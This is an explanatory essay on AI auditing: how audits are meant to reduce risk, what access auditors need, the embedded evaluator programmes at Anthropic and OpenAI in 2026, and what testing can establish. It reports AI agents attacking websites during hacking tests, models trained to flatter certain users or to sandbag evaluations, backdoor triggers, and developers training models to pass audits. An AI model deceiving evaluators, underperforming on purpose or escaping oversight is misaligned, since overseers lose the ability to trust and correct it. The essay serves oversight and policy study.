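# Theories of change for AI auditing: what audits are supposed to achieve and how they could fail

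## What an AI audit is and how it is supposed to reduce risk

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds it, against stated claims or standards. It ends in a reported judgement. Other industries have long relied on such examinations. Accountants check company books, and laboratories test consumer products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a paper with 48 authors from auditing groups, universities and policy institutes, concludes that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer goods, corporate accounts or food supply chains.

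Interest in AI audits rose sharply in 2026. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked business and government websites that year while their developers were having them tested for hacking ability. The heads of leading AI companies then committed to outside audits, and California's governor signed two laws about the people who would conduct them. In late September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

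An auditor produces only a report. The report reduces harm only if someone else acts on it, for example by fixing a model, delaying a release or turning down a contract. Proposals for auditing differ considerably on who would do this.

### Audits, evaluations and auditors

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Researchers give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations test for dangerous abilities, e.g. in hacking or biology, and others for bad conduct such as lying. An audit may draw on many evaluations, but it also needs a claim or standard to compare the results with.

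*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), illustrates the difference between an evaluation and an outside assessment of it. A developer might use questions about laboratory protocols to test whether its model could help someone past the hardest step in making a biological weapon. The model's score is the result of an evaluation. An outside assessor can then check whether the questions capture the step that experts consider hardest and whether they have the right difficulty. If they don't, a low score is weak evidence that the model couldn't provide that help.

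Writers on AI auditing use its terms inconsistently. Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" to companies as well as models, and use "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as a stated amount of computing power. Other writers treat "audit", "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and "impact assessment" as synonyms. Bogen warned in a May 2025 talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, that because of this inconsistency lawmakers can pass an auditing requirement, and companies can satisfy it, without either having decided what the audit is for.

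A third-party auditor belongs neither to the developer nor to its customers, but third-party auditors vary in how independent they are in practice. *Assessing AI* (Bogen 2025), a survey of assessment methods, measures independence by who controls which systems the assessor may examine, which questions the assessor may ask, and what becomes public. On this scale, a firm working under contract, with limits on what it may disclose, is moderately independent. A researcher with no contract can be more independent but often lacks the technical access to check whether a company's data are accurate, so greater independence often comes with less access.

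Auditors can examine a model or a company. When auditing a model, they might test whether it will help a user break into a computer network and how easily a user can get around its refusals. Company auditors check how well the company guards the model against theft, what it does with unreleased models, and who can stop a launch. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. For example, the website attacks of 2026 took place during testing, so an audit of only the products on sale would not have covered the arrangements that failed.

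Accountants audit against established rules, but many of the rules needed for auditing AI do not exist. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses "audit" to cover open-ended assessments of risk as well as compliance audits, which check conduct against well-defined rules. Brundage and colleagues (2026) ask auditors to verify a developer's own claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards where these exist. Checking claims alone would be inadequate, because a company that promises little can easily keep its promises.

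### Theories of change

A theory of change describes the causal steps by which people expect an activity to achieve its goal, and the assumptions each step depends on. For example, restaurant inspections might reduce food poisoning because inspectors close dirty kitchens, or because diners avoid restaurants with a poor grade in the window. The first requires inspectors to have the legal power to close kitchens, and the second requires diners to read the grades and have somewhere else to eat. If neither condition holds, even a thorough inspection can fail to reduce food poisoning.

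AI auditing has the same structure, though it is often left unstated. Bogen's survey sorts the goals of AI assessments into four groups: informing people about a system's risks, evaluating whether safeguards are adequate, communicating the results to those affected, and changing how companies behave. Bogen finds that nearly all these goals depend on an unstated assumption that an assessment will somehow lead an institution to reduce the risks it uncovers. Proposals differ on how this would happen.

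### Apollo Research's account of 2023

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) gives the most explicit account of how audits are supposed to reduce risk. Apollo tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and for misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies that the developers did not intend. When it wrote the post, it described the field as young and aimed to do the work it was recommending. It reported no measurements of the effects it predicted, so the post is best read as a careful list of hopes and conditions. Apollo also noted that its view might change.

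The post builds on the framework by Sharkey and colleagues, who were also at Apollo. They start from harm and work backwards. An AI system affects the world through its behaviour, meaning the outputs and actions it produces. Its behaviour depends partly on what it is able and inclined to do, and partly on its "affordances", meaning what its surroundings let it do, such as access to the internet, software tools, money and large numbers of users. The system's abilities and inclinations come from the model's internal structure, which training produces from data and computing power. People shape all of this. Engineers design training runs, product teams plan releases, security staff guard the model, and managers and regulators set the rules for everyone else.

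Affordances matter in this scheme because they can make an otherwise harmless ability usable. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between what a system could do under any conceivable circumstances, what it can do now, and what it could come to do by using its present resources to obtain more. Their example is GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but succeed if it can browse to an online calculator. Testing the model without a browser would therefore underestimate what it can do with one. They recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand a system's affordances, whether by releasing it to the public or by connecting it to new tools.

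Five kinds of audit follow, each aimed at a different stretch of the chain.

| Kind of audit | What auditors examine | How it is supposed to reduce harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI system evaluation | Abilities, tendencies and, where methods allow, internal workings | Developers learn that a system is dangerous before they release it |
| Training design audit | Data, computing power and plans for a training run | Developers avoid creating dangerous abilities in the first place |
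| Deployment audit | Who will get access, to what, and with which tools | Developers hold back or narrow a risky release |
| Security audit | Defences against theft, leaks, misuse and escape by the system itself | Nobody gains access that the developer did not mean to give |
| Governance audit | Decision-making in companies, regulators and auditing bodies | Institutions repair gaps in responsibility and bad incentives |

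Only the top row concerns the model alone. The others require the auditor to examine the company's plans and decisions, which takes access that only the developer can grant.

Apollo's boldest claim is that effective evaluations turn AI safety into an ordinary engineering problem, in which developers can make many attempts and learn from each. If nobody can detect a misaligned system before its release, the developer has to get alignment right on the first attempt, because the first failure may be a catastrophe. With effective evaluations, the developer can catch the failure in the laboratory and change the training method. The argument holds if evaluations are effective, but Apollo conceded in the same post that behavioural tests can at best prove that a dangerous ability is present, never that it is absent.

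Apollo claimed that using auditors from outside the company has further effects. Employees may judge a system leniently because they do not want to slow their colleagues down, and an outsider has less reason to do so. Several auditors using different methods will miss fewer faults than one. An organisation that works with many developers can carry good practices from one to the next, notice when one company's safety culture is worse than its competitors', and lend regulators expertise they lack. By making common safety problems visible, it might also ease the fear that rivals are racing ahead recklessly. Brundage and colleagues repeated several of these points in 2026 and added that developers face pressure to narrow the scope of safety work, or to sign it off early, as a launch approaches.

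An auditor that sees every developer's work also depends on a handful of clients, and Apollo named the resulting temptation to please them as a limit on its own theory of change. It also admitted that an auditing organisation has a reason to lobby for more regulation rather than good regulation.

Apollo listed eight assumptions on which the account depends. Three of them decide whether an audit has any force:

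- *Regulation demands external, independent audits.* If developers may choose their own auditors, Apollo expected them to favour cheap and lenient ones, with a race to the bottom in safety.
- *Regulation demands action after a worrying result.* In 2023 auditors could only make recommendations, which developers were free to ignore. Sharkey and colleagues put it bluntly: without enforceable plans, such as pausing training or blocking a release, "there is little purpose in doing these evaluations at all".
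- *Developers do not train against the audits.* A developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it while leaving the danger in place. Apollo suggested keeping some tests secret and using them sparingly, because even without deliberate cheating, repeated testing selects for models that happen to pass, including any that are good at deception.

The other assumptions are that current approaches to alignment can work at all, that audits stay affordable, that a system cannot escape before anyone audits it, that only a few organisations can build the most powerful systems, and that researchers get better at interpreting models' internal workings.

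Three years later, the first assumption still does not hold across the United States. The September pledge is voluntary. California has passed legislation on standards for verifiers and on a registry, and a group of experts is considering whether to also require evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act would require each very large frontier developer to retain a licensed verifier, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), but it is only a proposal in Congress. The attacks during testing also cast doubt on the assumption about escape. Apollo meant a model copying itself out of the developer's computers, which is different from these attacks, but the assumption rested on the premise that little can go wrong before the auditors arrive.

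### Four steps from a fault to its correction

Every version of the theory requires the same four things, though the vocabulary differs. First, the auditor needs enough access to see the fault. Second, the auditor needs the skill and adequate tests to recognise it as a fault. Third, the auditor must report it truthfully, even when the report displeases a paying client, and fourth, someone must act on the report.

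Each step matters only if the earlier ones have succeeded, so the chance that an audit leads to a correction is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(corrected) = P(seen) × P(recognised, if seen) × P(reported, if recognised) × P(acted on, if reported)

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI. Some invented values show how they combine. Let auditors have a 0.7 chance of access to the evidence of a given fault, a 0.6 chance of recognising it once they have that access, a 0.8 chance of reporting it truthfully, and let the report have a 0.5 chance of leading to action. Then

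0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.168,

or about 17%. Of a hundred faults, seventy lie within the auditors' view; they recognise forty-two, report about thirty-four, and somebody corrects seventeen. None of the four numbers looks disastrous by itself, and the system still leaves five faults in six where they were.

If research on testing raises the chance of recognition from 0.6 to 0.9, the share of faults corrected rises to 25%. If lawmakers or customers instead raise the chance of action from 0.5 to 0.9, the share rises to 30%. Raising the chance of truthful reporting to 0.9 brings it to only 19%, because that chance started at 0.8. The chances are multiplied together, so the result grows in proportion to the increase in any one of them, and raising the weakest step to a given level gains the most. A weak step also limits the total. With action at 0.5, half the faults would remain uncorrected even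 if auditors saw, recognised and reported all of them.

The same arithmetic makes Apollo's point about using several auditors more precise. One auditor with the values above sees and recognises 42% of faults. Two auditors whose failures are independent would together catch 66%. But if both work under the same restrictions, so that the same 30% of faults is hidden from each and only their recognition is independent, they would catch 59%. Adding more auditors under those restrictions could not raise the figure above 70%.

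This product of probabilities is a simplification. It treats all faults as equally serious, though the most serious may also be the hardest to detect. It also treats the steps as separate, though in practice they interact. For example, a developer may grant deep access on condition that it controls publication, which raises the first probability and lowers the third. Nor can anyone estimate the product by counting successes. Brundage and colleagues point to tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which uncovered problems that developers fixed before release. These cases show that the whole chain can work, but not how often it does, because there is no record of the faults that every tester missed.

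### Who acts on the findings

Several parties might act on an audit's findings, and each needs something different from the auditor. The developer can fix a fault if the auditor reports it early enough and in enough technical detail. Customers and insurers can withhold business or charge more, but they need results they can understand and compare, and most will never see the confidential version. A government can fine a company or block a release if the law gives it the power and defines what counts as failure. A rival developer that trusts an audit of its competitor's precautions has less reason to cut its own for fear of falling behind.

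One report seldom suits every audience. Brundage and colleagues propose full reports for company boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. Bogen has seen companies take an interest in a problem that an assessment identified and then set it aside, and she recommends deciding the consequences of each possible result before the assessment begins.

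Auditing may also prevent faults, since a developer that expects an audit has a reason to be careful. The product of four probabilities leaves out this deterrent effect.

Organisations that favour outside scrutiny want different things from it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit co-founded by Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, has an ambitious goal. In *The Launch of AVERI* (2026), Brundage writes that it aims to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". The paper he led calls for deep access to non-public information, graded levels of assurance, and wide participation, because careful developers would otherwise bear burdens that careless ones escape. The Frontier Model Forum takes a narrower view. Its report states that outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work, and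 describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. One function it lists is to provide a developer with extra expertise or staff, which can improve safety but does little to verify the developer's claims. The Forum represents the companies being assessed, but its point that internal teams know their own systems best is fair.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil rights organisation where Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab, supports outside assessment but distrusts much of what is currently called that. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed scheme could "do more to protect AI companies than people", for instance by overlooking the harms that affect people most. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports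 CDT work arguing that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. Bogen's own objection concerns the last of the four steps. She said in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

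## What auditors may see and publish

A developer knows far more about its AI model than any outsider does, including what data it was trained on, which tests it failed during development, and how the company uses it internally before release. An auditor learns most of this from the developer, which has a reputation to protect. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that share non-public information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also heavily influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

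A developer can therefore keep a fault out of public view either by withholding the evidence from the auditor or by showing the evidence and restricting what the auditor publishes. It can do both without lying. For example, an auditor who doesn't know that an internal test exists won't ask for its results, so the developer can answer every question truthfully without mentioning them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it aimed to close the gap between what outside evaluators understand about a frontier developer's systems and what the developer understands.

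### What each kind of access can reveal

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that how effective an audit is depends on the auditor's access. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than send inputs and read outputs. Developers also provided some background documents, such as model cards (short published descriptions of a model). Some companies wanted to keep access this limited. While lobbying over the EU's AI law in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

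An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. This is enough to run a standard set of test questions, or to try by hand to talk the model past its refusals. Such tests can reveal faults that appear often or that the auditor already suspects. They are poor at finding rare faults, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Suppose a fault appears on one ordinary prompt in a million. An auditor who sends 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a service that answers ten million a day would produce it about ten times a day. Backdoors are an extreme case of a rare fault, in which the model behaves normally until it receives a particular trigger that someone planted during training.

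Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced an answer. Many AI products combine a model with filters that screen inputs and outputs. If the product refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, an outsider can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without the filter.

A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination although its reasoning is biased. This can happen even if the developer has not trained it to pass those tests.

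White-box access lets auditors inspect a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer) and its gradients, which show how the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Gradients make the search for failures much more efficient, because auditors can calculate which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a forbidden answer. A black-box attacker has to alter the prompt, look at the answer and try again. Withstanding a gradient-based attack is therefore stronger evidence of a model's safety than withstanding trial and error alone.

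Auditors with white-box access can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. This can bring out abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove. Without fine-tuning, an auditor might conclude that a model can't help build a weapon when a little more training would restore the ability. Anyone who stole the weights could do that training. Activations may also show that a model has knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers, though the methods for reading activations are still immature.

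Casper and colleagues use "grey-box access" for the many partial arrangements between black-box and white-box access. An auditor might see, for example, the probabilities that a model assigned to the words it could have produced. The most generous version, "de facto white-box access", lets auditors run any procedure they like on the model but not copy its weights. It allows every testing technique on the paper's list that full white-box access does, so a developer can permit the strongest tests without handing over the model.

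When a developer publishes its model's weights, outsiders can inspect them without permission. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, publishes a list of its evaluations alongside *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It marks its reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, and those on DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers publish weights, as having no company involvement. But an auditor can't learn from the weights alone how the developer trained the model or what the developer knew when releasing it.

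Some checks require what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access: training data, source code, documentation, deployment plans and the results of internal tests. Brundage and colleagues would add governance records, accounts of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff. With the training data, an auditor can check whether it included the test questions, since a high score may then reflect memorization rather than ability. Internal test results show which weaknesses the developer already knows about, so the auditor can concentrate on finding others. Only records and interviews can reveal that a manager overrode a failed test to meet a launch date, because that fault isn't in the model.

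Unlike black-box access, outside-the-box access doesn't by itself let an auditor test the model. Most of the documents it provides are the developer's own account of its work, so an auditor who only reads them depends on the developer's honesty and diligence. An auditor who can also test the model can compare that account with the model's behaviour.

Casper and colleagues argue from published research on attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning. They did not give several auditors different access to the same system and count the faults each found, so they can't say how many more faults deeper access would uncover. Some of them worked at Apollo Research, which has an interest in better access. It is harder to dispute their more modest conclusion that nobody can interpret an audit's result without knowing what access and methods the auditor had.

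Developers have since become more open with some auditors. In a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The access included raw chains of thought, the unedited text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

### Four levels of assurance

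Readers of an audit need a quick way to tell how much the auditor could check. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The authors describe this level as the peak of practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company. The authors recommend this level as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.

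At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out "materially significant deception" by the company. The authors consider neither level technically or organisationally feasible yet, and propose research and early pilots to make them so. One difficulty is that even an auditor who can examine everything a company shows may miss a model that the company hasn't mentioned. Ruling out hidden models might require accounting for all the company's computing power, which is a much larger task than testing the models on display.

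Audit findings can also go out of date. Companies constantly change their models and the surrounding software, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Under their proposal, auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and use automated checks to follow fast-changing software. Auditors can't do all this in a single visit of a few weeks, even if the company is completely open.

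### The embedded programmes of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, auditors who work inside the developer's offices and systems. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models, according to the passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026). He committed Anthropic to this immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi.

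OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. According to the Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but they worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the auditors had no independent right to disclose that it had done so.

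Anthropic announced its programme on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted text. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

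Those terms belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Auditors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Auditors in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after that review. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also an evaluator. For now, METR has wider access and publication rights than any other evaluator.

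OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It consists of pilots with four organisations:

- *Apollo Research* will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the goal as finding out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. The team will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
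- *METR* will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope.
- *Transluce*, a non-profit research lab, will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Its staff start in early December and stay for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
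- *Goodfire*, a company that studies models' internal workings, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes, though it will also publish some of what it learns. This is closer to technical assistance than to an audit.

The table compares the main terms. The Anthropic terms come from NDTV and Clubic, and the OpenAI terms come mostly from Transluce and company statements that thezvi quotes.

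| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six METR employees | Six from Apollo; further teams from METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's September commitment | Four months for Apollo; six weeks for Transluce |
| Systems open | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see, minus customer data, privileged material and architecture | Selected models, training checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training), data and records, depending on each pilot's scope |
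| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo may talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | METR publishes without Anthropic's approval | Apollo publishes two reports, with limits on what it may take from conversations; Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic may require it in narrow categories; METR may object publicly | OpenAI may request it for confidential information; Apollo and Transluce may explain how it affects their conclusions |

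Apollo can publish something it learns in conversation, such as an engineer's remark that a monitor was switched off for a week, only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings, but if a remark is true and has no document behind it, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

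### Altman's pledge

OpenAI's pilots fall well short of the terms that Altman said he would match. Amodei proposed ongoing access, but the pilots are temporary. OpenAI and Transluce do intend to follow theirs with another engagement of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce says its own access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Thezvi points out that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, but its agreed assessment covers a single training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR proposed.

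The pilots come closest to meeting the pledge on training. Apollo will see training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training, and METR will be able to test intermediate versions of a model from the company's largest training run, neither of which a black-box auditor could do.

Critics object most to OpenAI's control over whom the auditors meet. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Her remarks appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

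Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't leave the company with the final say on so much. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and ask the company for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

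The reply is a reasonable defence of starting small. OpenAI invited four credible organisations voluntarily, and temporary pilots may well lead to something broader. But it is a weaker explanation of the gap between the pilots and the pledge, because Anthropic also had no established standards to follow and still agreed to broader terms with METR a month earlier. A right to ask for more access also leaves the decision with OpenAI. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved and declined, so outsiders will have some basis for judging those decisions.

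SE Gyges argued in September, before the terms of Anthropic's programme were public, that METR had too few staff to check a company of Anthropic's size and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had there. Six people with broad access can still examine only a small part of what a large company does. The announced terms don't resolve the revocation problem, because access still depends on Anthropic's permission.

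### The dismissed researchers

An auditor who interviews staff also needs them to speak freely. At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI first said, as reported in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, that an investigation had confirmed that three people "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

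The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wrote that OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He also wrote that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports both statements.

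After the three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October, the company responded that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information, but didn't specify what they had shared. In their letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

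Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, but the effect on other employees may depend little on the answer. On either account, people lost their jobs after disputes about what they told outsiders, and OpenAI has not said publicly exactly what it considered unacceptable. Employees who can't tell what is safe to say have a reason to say less. Wang wrote that colleagues who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next". The letter also claimed that the company's handling of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid. That is one side's account, and conversations that employees avoided are hard to count.

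OpenAI's November rules could make it easier for some employees to talk to auditors and harder for others. An employee on the approved list has clear permission to talk, which Korbak apparently thought he had. If an employee who isn't on the list brings Apollo a concern, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing it in substance. Anyone who fears the company's reaction is unlikely to accept that condition. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would avoid the problem.

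### What secrecy protects

Developers have good reasons to keep some information from the public, and a few good reasons to keep it from auditors. A detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help the people they are meant to stop. Customers' conversations and files are private, and an auditor can often do without them. Legal advice is less useful if clients can't talk to their lawyers in confidence.

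Trade secrets are harder to deal with. AI companies worry that auditors' staff could take proprietary information to rivals, The Straits Times reports, and Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because METR may also work for other developers. Apollo counted the spread of good practices from one company to the next as a benefit of outside auditing, but auditors could spread trade secrets in the same way. Yet the same information may bear on a model's risks. Its architecture, for instance, may affect how much of its reasoning appears as text that a monitor can read. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, which leaves the company to judge when its own secret is relevant to safety.

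The risk of leaks is a better reason to supervise auditors' access than to refuse it. Casper and colleagues propose software interfaces that let auditors run tests without copying the model, secure rooms for research, and legal agreements like those auditors in other industries already sign. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material on site to only part of the audit team. For information too sensitive even for that, they suggest AI-written summaries, although an auditor would then have to trust the model that wrote them. Anthropic also prevents METR researchers who collaborate with it on other projects from seeing the embedded team's work.

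These measures help an auditor see more, but the public can still read only what the auditor may publish. The main proposed remedy is for auditors to say publicly what they couldn't see or print. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. If readers know that a developer withheld something, they can be suspicious, which gives a developer with nothing to hide a reason to disclose it. A developer faces no such pressure when readers don't know that anything was withheld, which is why the terms of OpenAI's summer pilot were a serious weakness and the right to mention redactions in the autumn agreements is an improvement.

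At the start of its Frontier Risk Report, METR states that, except where noted, no further redacted information from the participating companies was important to the report's conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a version of an Anthropic risk report containing five passages that the public version omits, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where its conclusions depended on evidence that readers couldn't see. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make them easier to compare with those of other audits.

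A reader who learns from such a statement that a redaction weakened the evidence for a conclusion still can't check that conclusion, and has to rely on the auditor's judgement. A ban on publishing anything about a whole subject is worse than a redacted passage. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but isn't allowed to publish any results about such models, even though the developer's staff may already be using them with fewer safeguards than customers get. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to that committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them.

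## What tests and investigations can establish

An auditor with access to the evidence of a fault still has to recognise the fault, usually by testing the model and sometimes by reading records of what it did. As Apollo conceded, a test can prove that a dangerous ability is present but never that it is absent. If a model writes working malware once, and the auditor can repeat the result, the auditor has shown that the model has that ability. Proving that an ability is absent would mean ruling it out in every situation the model might meet, so a run of good behaviour, however long, shows only that failures are probably rarer than some rate.

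### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and an auditor runs n independent tests that resemble those uses. The chance that the auditor sees no failure at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Statisticians usually find the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%, and treat any higher failure rate as ruled out with 95% confidence. That value is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the method is called the "rule of three". After 300 clean runs, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. A model with a 1% failure rate would still complete all 300 runs without a failure about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.049.

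The 1% is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be zero. But the auditor can't rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean 100,000 failures over ten million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. That may be feasible for short questions that a computer can mark, but it isn't feasible for tasks that take an AI agent hours.

The rule also holds only if real use resembles the test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to give nothing but positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and to behave normally with everyone else. An auditor who never claimed to work at Anthropic could run that model three million times and see nothing wrong. To catch the behavior, the auditor has to think of the right situation or find a method that uncovers it.

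### Why tests miss faults

A test measures what a model did with the auditor's prompts and tools in the time available, and the model may be capable of more. Sometimes the auditor causes the shortfall, for instance by writing poor instructions. The model may also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this could happen. A dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. An honest developer could try to remove such an ability but only hide it. A future model might also hold back for reasons of its own.

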